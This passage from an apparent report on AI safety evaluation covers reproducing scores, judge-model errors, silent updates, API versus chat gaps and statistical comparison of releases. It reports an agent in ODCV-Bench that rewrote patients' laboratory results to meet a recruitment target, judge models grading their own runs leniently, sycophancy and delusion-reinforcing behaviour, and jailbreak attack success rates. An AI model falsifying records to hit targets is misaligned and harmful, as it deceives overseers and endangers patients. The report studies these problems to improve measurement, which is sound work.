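| Korea's six | A | 46.4 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| Korea's six | B | 60.0 | 52.9 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
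| Korea's six | C | 36.5 | 38.0 | 19.2 | 18.3 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are difficult to reproduce with independently built software. The gap between 58.3% and 35.0% for model B supports this and is probably too large to be chance, but it comes almost entirely from whether the agent did its job correctly. On safety alone, the two institutes' figures never differ by more than 7.5 points, which could be chance with 50 to 60 runs behind each figure. Both institutes found model B the safest and disagreed only about the order of models A and C on Singapore's tasks.

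Small differences in counting rules also affected the results. Singapore left out 17 of its 180 runs of Korea's tasks because they reached a step limit set to save time, while Korea left out none. On those tasks, model A was safe and correct in exactly 12 runs at each institute, which was 21.4% of the runs Singapore counted and 20.0% of those Korea counted.

An agent that gives up early never gets the chance to leak anything, so the institutes recorded how often a safety criterion didn't apply. For model C on Korea's tasks, this happened 2.5% of the time in Singapore's runs and 19.1% in Korea's. The safety rates leave out these cases, so they don't show that Korea's runs tested the model's safety less often.

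The institutes' tests were not fully independent. Both used the same tasks and criteria, and the same model as the judge and the simulated user. The scores would probably have differed more if each institute had written its own tasks and chosen its own judge.

The shared criteria may be the most useful part of the exercise. Where they could, the institutes replaced broad questions with factual ones, such as whether an email contained API keys (passwords for software) rather than whether it contained sensitive information. When people checked a sample, they agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. They agreed on every criterion in 91.7% of Singapore's runs. Agreement was much higher than in the third exercise, which had disagreement on 15% to 41% of tasks, but the two exercises used different tasks and languages, so their results aren't directly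 comparable.

### Which differences in setup matter?

Many changes to a test setup do not significantly affect the results. In another part of the third exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on hacking challenges and varied the temperature, instructions, tools and token limit. Seah and colleagues report that most of these changes had no significant effect on the success rate, although one model did worse at higher temperatures. South Korea's institute tested an agent on the fraud and leakage tasks at 11 temperatures and found no significant difference in its behaviour.

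An evaluator can't assume that these settings won't affect other models' scores, especially since temperature affected only one of the two models on the hacking challenges. The evaluator can, however, change one setting at a time and publish how much the score changes. A regulator who gets a different result would then have some idea of whether the setup could explain the gap.

### What makes scores easier to reproduce?

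Sharing code prevents accidental differences like the ones on GSM8K, but it also spreads any mistakes in the code. A regulator could first run the developer's code to confirm the original score, then replace the judge, the prompts or the software one at a time. If replacing the judge changes the score a lot, people can look at the responses on which the two judges disagree.

This is much easier with a full record of the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to keep everything the model and the judge wrote, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings. The provider matters because companies can run the same open model in different ways, which can change what it can do.

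Even when evaluators use the same criteria and judge for every model, differences in scores can come from the marking rather than the outputs, because a judge can make more mistakes on one model than on another. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the same judge gave two equally unsafe systems scores of 46% and 60%. The guide therefore goes too far in saying that using the same criteria and judge rules out differences in marking.

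The guide also covers few safety scores. It mostly addresses tests of ability and excludes red teaming, refusal tests, tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Much of the advice, such as keeping full records, would also work for those tests, but the network has not yet agreed on practices designed for them.

The network built its guide on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft came out on 30 January 2026 and was open for public comment until 31 March. The network's July guide still links to this draft. Even a final version would not oblige a developer to publish the details that a second evaluator needs.

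In August 2026, NIST also released a draft framework that helps organisations design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital that tests a chatbot on its own patients' questions will probably get a more useful score than from a general test. But nobody can compare that score directly with another hospital's unless the two tests share some questions and criteria.

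### Which responses should people check?

The network's guide recommends checking a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. Because a judge's error rates can differ between models, each model needs its own sample. The guide also mentions prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's average error from the human-checked sample and subtracts it from the judge's score on all the responses.

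When failures are rare, the accuracy of the estimated failure rate depends heavily on which responses people check. Suppose they have time to check 1,000 of the 10,000 responses from before, which have a true failure rate of 2%. If they check a random 1,000 and ignore the judge, their estimate will typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference does slightly worse with the same sample, at about 0.5 points, because so many of the judge's flags are false alarms. If people instead check all 474 flagged responses and a random 526 of the others, and weight the results to match the full set, the typical error falls to about 0.2 points.

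Checking some unflagged responses also provides the evidence on missed failures that *A Coin Flip for Safety* lacks. In this example, though, the judge misses only 20 failures among 9,526 unflagged responses, so a sample of 526 would contain about one missed failure. To estimate the number of missed failures well, people would have to check thousands more responses, or write some harmful ones and see whether the judge catches them.

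## Is the model that was tested the model people use?

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about voting logistics. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), 14% of all answers in October were wrong or outdated, as were one in three of Claude's answers. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

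Separate error rates for the two interfaces would settle most of this dispute. A score describes one system in one configuration, so evaluators can agree on a score even if the public uses a different system or configuration.

### What can change under one name?

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias, such as gpt-5, is a name that the provider can switch to newer versions. Aliases suit customers who always want the latest model, but a score published under an alias can go out of date while the name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases over nineteen months (Abraham and Bucknall, *Silent Updates*, 2026).

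Even a dated snapshot of a model may fix only its weights, the numbers set during training. Users get those weights together with several other parts, and the provider can change any of those other parts without changing the snapshot's name.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect on the fraud test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | more training, or storing the numbers with fewer digits to save money (quantization) | the model refuses different requests |
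| Safety filter | a stricter threshold | fewer scam messages reach the user |
| System prompt | a new instruction about fraud | the model becomes more suspicious of invoices |
| Routing | sensitive requests go to another model | the score describes a mixture of two models |
| Reasoning budget | less reasoning before each answer | the model misses more disguised requests |

Some of these changes are accidents or sabotage. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. The company blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

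A silent update is one that changes a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure tied to a version and date. DeepSeek's releases were not silent, because its release notes recorded them.

### Can an outsider match a score to a version?

Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine model providers and seven hosting companies disclose about their versions and changes. One author scored each provider on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary access to its API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model). The other checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree.

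| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes a map from aliases to current snapshots | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot in its safety evaluation | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider match a served response to the evaluation that describes it | 0 |

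OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't specify which dated snapshots produced them. Anthropic came closest to naming the tested snapshot in its card for Claude Opus 4.7, which states that evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some of the card's dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest figure is sensible for estimating the worst case, but it may not describe the released model.

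The zero in the last row reflects a demanding criterion, which requires a provider to let outsiders verify that the weights, system prompt and filters behind a response are the ones it tested. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. The other gaps would be much easier to close, since naming a snapshot takes one line in a system card. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

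Hosting companies add further differences. Microsoft's Azure by default turns on a content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 snapshot could have different failure rates on the two services. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision of each model's weights.

Another host, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code calculated from the files, so the code changes if the files change. It also keeps old versions available. A company can therefore tie a name permanently to one version, although customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

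### Does the chat interface behave like the API?

Researchers usually test models through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to the APIs and chat interfaces of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They turned off personalisation, sent each prompt to the API and the chat interface within seconds, and ran it five times.

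Across nine benchmarks, scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat interface, but some gaps were much larger. In a test of sycophancy, models read two versions of a personal conflict, with the moral roles reversed in the second. A model fails if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API.

The interface also changed some rankings. On the bias test BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat interface (90.8% to 93.9%). The test had only 200 questions, so chance may explain part of this reversal.

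Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chat interface. For five of the systems, they added publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' system prompts. The average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy. The copied prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and the two interfaces may not use the same snapshot of the model. The study is therefore good evidence that the scores differ, but it can't show why.

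A fixed correction wouldn't solve the problem, because the direction of the gap varies between models. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that three of four models were more sycophantic in the chat interface than through the API. The fourth, DeepSeek, was less sycophantic in the chat interface, where its rate on moral questions was 43.0%, compared with 82.3% through the API.

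*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) also found that one model behaved worse through the API than in the chat interface. The researchers held 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user was open to conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania. They scored how many harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing delusions, the model showed and how strong they were. ChatGPT-4o averaged 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 averaged 2.0 and 2.3, a difference that could easily be chance with 14 conversations on each interface.

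The gap between API and web scores can also change over time. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast gave a pseudo-scientific claim a score of about 75 through the API and 72 on the web in November 2025. In a later round, the API score was still 75, but the web average had fallen to 5.5. A tester who monitored only the API would have missed the drop.

The surest way to test the chatbot people use is through its public interface. Outside researchers may find this slow, and providers' terms may restrict automated use of their websites. Developers can avoid both problems by sending test prompts through their own production systems.

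### Why did two tests under one name disagree?

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results with an August run of SpiralBench, the benchmark that supplied their opening prompts. Both tests used the API name gpt-5-chat-latest. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour (such as suggesting that the user seek help), but in October helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour.

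A change in the model is the most likely explanation. ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so a difference in how the two groups ran the test probably wasn't the cause. But according to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias for the snapshot currently used in ChatGPT, so users had no reason to expect a fixed model. Kirgis and colleagues' own second test detected the improvement, so they go too far in arguing that such changes make benchmarking practically useless.

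Even a model with a dated name, which should stay fixed, may have changed between May and June 2026. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a judge. An agent tried different ways of answering and gradually favoured those the judge preferred. Liu measured how much the preferences learned on one kind of task affected the agent on another, and counted values above 0.5 as strong. Eight runs in May averaged about 1.2 in one direction and 1.1 in the other. Eight runs of the same procedure in June all gave exactly zero. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation.

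The evidence for that conclusion is weak because it comes from a single case, and Liu sent the requests through a third-party proxy, which could have failed or switched models itself. When Liu repeated the test through another service on 27 June, the effect was back, at about 1.0 and 1.2. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to change it back, or the two services would have had to supply different versions.

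An exact zero in every run also looks more like a technical fault than a change in the judge's preferences. The agent chooses its methods partly at random, so runs should differ at least slightly. Liu's result is a good reason to distrust scores obtained through an intermediary, but it doesn't show that OpenAI altered a dated snapshot.

### How can outsiders detect a change?

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) at ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and requested one token in return. They recorded the log probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely next tokens. A small change to the model's weights usually shifts these numbers, even if the model still chooses the same token.

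Log probabilities also fluctuate when nothing has changed, partly because of the rounding differences that make answers vary at temperature zero. The researchers therefore compared averages. If token i has an average log probability of a_i over 24 hourly samples and b_i over the next 24, and there are k tokens, the statistic is

S = Σ |a_i − b_i| / k

Suppose the averages for two tokens move from −0.5 and −1.5 to −0.7 and −1.1. The differences are 0.2 and 0.4, so S is 0.3. The researchers flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule produces few false alarms but misses small changes.

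The monitoring detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight models also made up most of the monitoring, so the rates are more informative than the counts. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.3 per endpoint-year. The other seven providers, which served open-weight models, had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint-year. OpenAI alone had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint-year (3/6.9, by the rule of three).

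The researchers had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025, but none explained them. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

A flagged change may not affect safety. At one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that converts tokens into text. The method could also miss a change that matters, such as a new filter for fraud requests, which might not affect the response to "x". It works best as a cheap way for evaluators to decide when to rerun a safety test. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned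 log probabilities.

A later method needs only the model's text output. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which a model's most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, such a prompt gets different answers on different tries, and even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It disclosed the change, but customers who missed the changelog could have gone on using the old name without knowing that the model had been replaced.

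Sometimes the provider doesn't know about a change either. The same paper mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A duty to disclose deliberate changes would not have helped, but regular monitoring might have.

Monitoring can also show which host is more reliable for running a test. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared companies that serve the open model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, was completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint flagged a change. A third company, Parasail, confirmed that a change flagged in December came after it switched hardware providers following a machine failure.

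Evaluators can also track a safety behaviour directly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a website that records how often OpenAI's services flag Wikipedia pages on sensitive topics. The site lists the model and date beside each result, so readers can see that part of the record switches from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025.

### Would product certification work for AI models?

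Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, has rules for this problem. A certificate covers a specific version of a product in a specific configuration. A developer that changes the product can submit an analysis of how the changes affect security. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it can extend the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. Major changes require a new evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply.

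AI developers could easily copy the first part. A provider could give each combination of weights, system prompt, filters and settings its own identifier, publish it with the safety scores, and return it with every response. Outsiders would still have to trust that the identifier was accurate, but they could see when it changed. A hash of the system prompt would be enough to show a change without revealing the prompt.

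The analysis of changes is harder to apply to AI models. A firewall's developer can often show that a new help menu doesn't touch the code that blocks traffic. But extra training typically alters all of a model's weights and can affect answers on unrelated subjects, as Chauvin and colleagues pointed out in 2025. A written description of the training can't show that the refusal rate stayed the same, so under a strict rule, almost every change to the weights would count as major.

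Many AI safety tests are much cheaper to repeat than a Common Criteria evaluation. A developer could rerun a fixed set of tests after every change and order a full evaluation if the scores changed by more than they usually vary between runs. This approach would catch common failures better than rare ones.

Abraham and Bucknall propose something similar, with three kinds of trigger:

- A large change in abilities or refusal behaviour would require a full re-evaluation.
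- A smaller but measurable drift in behaviour would require the provider to update its documentation.
- A change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing, would require a public log entry within a fixed time.

The rule for components seems the most practical, because providers know when they edit a prompt or filter and, unlike the other two rules, it needs no agreed threshold. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations. They also warn that providers could keep behaviour stable on the reference tests while it drifts elsewhere, and suggest rotating the tests or giving trusted outsiders private ones.

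Certification can also discourage urgent fixes. A security patch may take a product outside its certificate, and customers must then choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a patched version without a certificate. AI rules could avoid this by letting a provider install a filter immediately in urgent cases, provided it logs the change and reruns the tests soon afterwards.

### What happens when a model is retired?

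Tying a score to a snapshot is much less useful once nobody can run that snapshot. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight models on one commercial host in May and June 2026. The host withdrew four of them on 15 July, so no one can repeat the study there as designed. Sarkar also cites an earlier case in which Johnson and Obradovich could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003.

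Another service sometimes keeps offering a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. Researchers might learn something about the old model by testing it on Bedrock, but differences in filters or software could affect the score.

Open weights are a more durable solution because evaluators can save them, record a hash and run the same version years later. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) fixed the exact versions of the open-weight models it tested and of the software that ran them. For GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, it recorded the model name and the time of each run because the model behind the name might change.

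All eight of Sarkar's models were open, so other researchers may still be able to download the four that the host withdrew. They would be testing the weights on a new machine, without any prompts, filters or quantization that the original host had added. To be able to repeat a test of a complete service, evaluators also need copies of those parts, which usually only the provider has. For closed models, a regulator could require the provider to keep retired systems available to auditors for a fixed period.

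Saved responses are easy to keep and can partly substitute for access to the model. Sarkar kept 293 raw outputs and could later check their accuracy without access to the models. A developer that saved all 200 responses from the fraud test could have a new judge mark them after the chatbot was no longer available. But the developer could not find out how the chatbot would have responded to a new kind of scam.

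## Can the scores of successive releases be compared?

A developer can most easily support the claim that a new release is safer than the last one when it knows exactly which two releases it compared and the test hasn't changed. Even then, the difference between the scores combines a real change in the model, a change in how the test responds to the model, and noise.

Suppose the old release of the fraud chatbot really fails on 12% of the prompts and the new one on 8%. The judge catches 90% of the old release's failures and wrongly flags 3% of its harmless responses, so the expected score is 13.4%. When the new release declines to write a scam, it often first explains how the scam works so that people can avoid it. The judge still catches 90% of the new release's failures but flags 8% of its harmless responses, so the expected score is 14.6%. With some noise, the published scores might be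 13.5% and 15.5%.

| Part of the difference | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Real improvement of 4 points, as this judge registers it | −3.5 |
| Extra false alarms on the new release | +4.6 |
| Noise | +0.9 |
| Difference between the published scores | +2.0 |

The new release is safer, but its score is worse. The general formula, leaving out noise, is

expected difference = (TPR − FPR) × real change + ΔTPR × a + ΔFPR × (1 − a)

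TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates on the old release, ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the changes in those rates on the new release, and a is the new release's true failure rate. If the rates don't change, only the first term remains and the judge only rescales the difference, as *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) also notes. Here, the measured difference is 87% of the real one.

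### Why can an unchanged judge favour one release?

A judge model's rating depends on how a response is written as well as on what it contains. A new release may write longer answers, add more warnings or sound more confident, and any of these can change how often the judge is wrong.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured this effect in coding agents that tried to fix real software problems. Automatic tests showed whether each fix worked, and three judge models also judged the fixes. Li compared 20 pairs of agent versions on 250 problems, which gave 60 combinations of judge and pair. In 32 of them, the judge's errors differed enough between the two versions to detectably distort the comparison. In eight, the judge's verdicts alone would have indicated an improvement that the automatic tests could not confirm.

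The judges also accepted failed fixes more often when a more capable agent had written them, probably because a better agent's mistakes look more convincing. In a separate test of two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point difference in success because it penalised a habit that the official scoring ignored.

These results measure whether agents succeed at tasks, not whether they are safe. A safety judge could make similar mistakes, for example if a new model gives harmful instructions in a more careful, educational tone. The two judges that often misclassified Claude 2.1's safe answers show that style can affect safety scores too.

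Correcting the new score with error rates measured on the old release doesn't solve the problem. In the fraud example, this correction changes the expected score from 14.6% to 13.3%, but the true rate is 8%. The estimated change is wrong by 5.3 points, compared with 5.1 points without correction. In Li's coding data, the same kind of correction raised the typical error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction may not suit both equally well.

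Some monitoring tools periodically have the judge re-mark a fixed set of old responses. This can reveal that the judge has changed, but not that an unchanged judge handles a new model's responses differently. Having people mark a sample of both releases' responses to the same prompts is more reliable.

### When the same settings are unfair

Fixed settings can also suit one release better than another. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used a test of whether models write secure code. The test originally allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, which was too few for newer models that reason before they answer. The researchers raised the limit to 65,536 tokens for most models and reused older results for four models that don't reason first. The comparison was fairer than it would have been under the old limit, even though the settings were less uniform.

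An output limit that is too low can make a new release look safer than it is. Suppose the release would fail on 24 of 200 fraud prompts, but the limit cuts off 30 responses before the answer starts, including 12 of the failures. If the scoring code counts empty responses as passes, the measured failure rate is 6% instead of 12%. If it leaves them out, the rate is 12 of 170, or 7.1%.

The prompt format can have a similar effect. If the scoring code looks for an answer in a particular layout, it may wrongly score a clear answer from a release that is worse at following that layout. Identical settings are also sometimes impossible. Santos de Moura and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 for every model except GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which accept only 1.

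A developer can compare two releases under identical settings or under the settings that each release's users normally get. The second comparison is usually more relevant to users. Where possible, the developer should run both releases under both sets of settings. If the new release is safer in each case, the choice of settings matters much less.

### Comparing prompt by prompt

Noise is the easiest part to reduce because both releases can answer the same prompts. Suppose the old release fails on 24 of 200 prompts (12%) and the new one fails on 14 (7%). The table shows how the results overlap.

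| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old release passes | 174 | 2 |
| Old release fails | 12 | 12 |

A tester who has only the two percentages must treat them as if they came from separate sets of prompts. The standard error of the 5-point difference is then about 2.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.7-point increase in failures to a 10.7-point decrease, so the new release might be no safer.

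A paired comparison compares the two releases prompt by prompt. They got the same result on 186 prompts, and the new release did better on 12 of the other 14. The standard error falls to about 1.8 points, and the interval runs from a 1.4-point to an 8.6-point decrease. If the releases were equally safe, so that each was equally likely to do better on any of the 14 prompts, a split at least this lopsided would occur only 1.3% of the time.

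The reason is that some prompts are harder than others for both releases. With separate sets of prompts, one release might simply get an easier set. In a paired comparison, a hard prompt is hard for both, so much of its effect cancels. In symbols, for the results A and B on each prompt,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The more often the releases fail on the same prompts, the larger the covariance and the smaller the noise.

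Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 164 programming problems and models that solve about half of them. If only the models' overall averages are compared, a difference has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing, which compares the models problem by problem, reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing cancels differences between problems, but averaging is needed to reduce the randomness in each model's answers. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so the gain on safety tests could be larger or smaller.

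Pairing the releases' results by prompt needs no extra responses, but an outsider can do it only if the developer publishes the result for every prompt. Related prompts also need to be grouped, so on the fraud test the tester should compare the releases goal by goal.

Pairing makes the estimated difference between two releases more precise, but it doesn't remove the judge's bias. If the judge is harsher on the new release, the estimate will still be biased against that release.

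### Do newer agents misbehave less?

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compares old and new models from nine product families. Its test, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target by breaking a rule. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25.

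Each scenario has two versions. One tells the agent that it must reach the target, while the other only makes the target seem important. A panel of four judge models graded each run from 0 to 5, and a median grade of 3 or more counted as misbehaviour. The table shows the percentage of runs with misbehaviour and 95% intervals from a comparison paired by scenario.

| Family | Old | New | Change in points | 95% interval |
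|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0 | 62.8 | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3 | 21.2 | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen, small | 39.2 | 43.8 | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5 | 33.8 | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM | 30.4 | 25.0 | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax | 42.5 | 35.9 | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen, large | 35.4 | 28.8 | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
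| Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6 | 43.8 | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

The rate fell in five families and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than the noise. With 40 scenarios, even Gemini's 11.8-point improvement could be due to chance. Without pairing, the intervals would be even wider. The separate intervals for Grok 4.20 (48.7% to 76.2%) and the small new Qwen model (30.0% to 57.5%) overlap, but the paired interval for their difference (5.2 to 32.9 points) excludes zero.

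Making nine comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. If no family had changed and the comparisons were independent, at least one of nine tests at the 5% level would give a false alarm about 37% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by nine. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, Grok's increase easily meets this stricter threshold, while GPT's falls just short.

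The judging may also have been slightly stricter on some of the new models. The four judges, from the Claude Opus, Gemini Pro, GPT and Grok families, were themselves among the new models in the table. To prevent favouritism, Li and colleagues excluded each judge's grades for its own runs and used the median of the other three. They seem to have used all four judges for the old models. If two judges grade a run as misbehaviour, that is enough to decide a median of three, but usually not a median of four.

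Excluding each model's grades of its own runs changed three runs each for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 from safe to misbehaving. Counting those grades would have made the increases about 11 points for GPT and 19 for Grok. These estimates are no better, because both models were somewhat lenient with themselves. A cleaner comparison would exclude the same judge for both the old and the new model. For now, the evidence that misbehaviour increased is strong for Grok and moderate for GPT.

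### When a model refuses less

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) compared two generations of models that accept both text and images. A team of 26 specialists wrote 726 prompts designed to get harmful answers. Half of the prompts included images and half were text only. People rated each response for harm from 1 to 5, which gave 82,256 ratings.

| Family | Attack success rate, old | Attack success rate, new |
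|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

GPT's rate rose overall and on prompts with images (from 9% to 27%), but it fell on text-only prompts (from 30% to 26%).

Both rounds used the same prompts, but the group of raters changed, from 17 raters in the first round to 12 in the second. In the study's statistical model, the standard error for a comparison with GPT-4o is about 0.06 for models from the same round as GPT-4o but 0.24 for models from the later one. Differences in strictness between the two groups of raters could explain most of this increase. They can't explain the whole pattern of results, because a stricter second group would tend to raise all four rates, and two of them fell.

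In the two families whose attack success rates rose, GPT and Claude, the new models also refused outright much less often than their predecessors. A change in refusals can raise the rate even if the model's answers are no more harmful than before. The table shows three invented chatbots, each tested on 200 harmful requests.

| Chatbot | Refused | Answered | Harmful answers | Harmful share of answers | Failure rate |
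|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 160 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 12% |
| New release that refuses less | 140 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 18% |
| New release that refuses less but answers more carefully | 120 | 80 | 24 | 30% | 12% |

The second chatbot's answers are as likely to be harmful as the first one's, but it answers more requests. The third has the same failure rate as the first but behaves differently. The failure rate is correct in each case, and 36 harmful answers are worse for the public than 24. But the developer also needs to know the cause, because the second chatbot may need to refuse more often, while the third needs to give safer answers to the requests it accepts. Publishing the refusal rate and the harmful share of answers alongside the failure rate shows the difference.

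Even the harmful share may not be fully comparable between releases. A new model may answer requests that its predecessor refused, and those requests may be more dangerous than the ones both models answer. The share can then rise even if the new model handles each request as well as the old one would have.

### When the number of attempts decides the result

Santos de Moura and colleagues studied seven model families, with three successive versions of each. They had 32 models answer each of 119 programming tasks 100 times, which produced 380,800 programs. Automatic tests checked whether each program worked and whether it resisted a specific attack.

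The main measure is the gap between how often a model produces working code and how often it produces code that is both working and secure. With one attempt per task, this gap is the share of programs that work but are insecure. With 50 attempts, it is the share of tasks for which the model produces at least one working program but none that is also secure.

The table shows the change in the gap, in percentage points, from the first version in four of the families. A negative number means the gap narrowed, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

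| Family | Middle version, 1 attempt | Newest version, 1 attempt | Middle version, 50 attempts | Newest version, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | −6.5* | −2.7 | −11.4* | −10.7* |
| Qwen | +0.5 | −5.0* | +7.4* | −3.3 |
| Z.ai | −1.4 | −4.6* | +4.2* | −7.7* |
| Moonshot | +0.5 | −3.7* | +3.6* | not significant |

Google's newest model shows a clear improvement with 50 attempts but not with one. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, comparing only the first and newest versions would miss the wider gap at the middle version. Some of these middle results may be due to chance, since the researchers tested 28 such changes without correcting for multiple comparisons. Unlike the versions before and after it, Qwen's middle version was a specialised coding model that doesn't reason before answering, so it isn't a typical successor.

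The choice of measure matters as much as the number of attempts. With one attempt, the share of Google's programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. The gap, meaning the share of all programs that worked but were insecure, fell only from about 31% to 28%. But among the programs that worked, the insecure share fell from about 44% to 30%, so a programmer who discards code that doesn't work would see a substantial improvement.

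### How small a change can a test detect?

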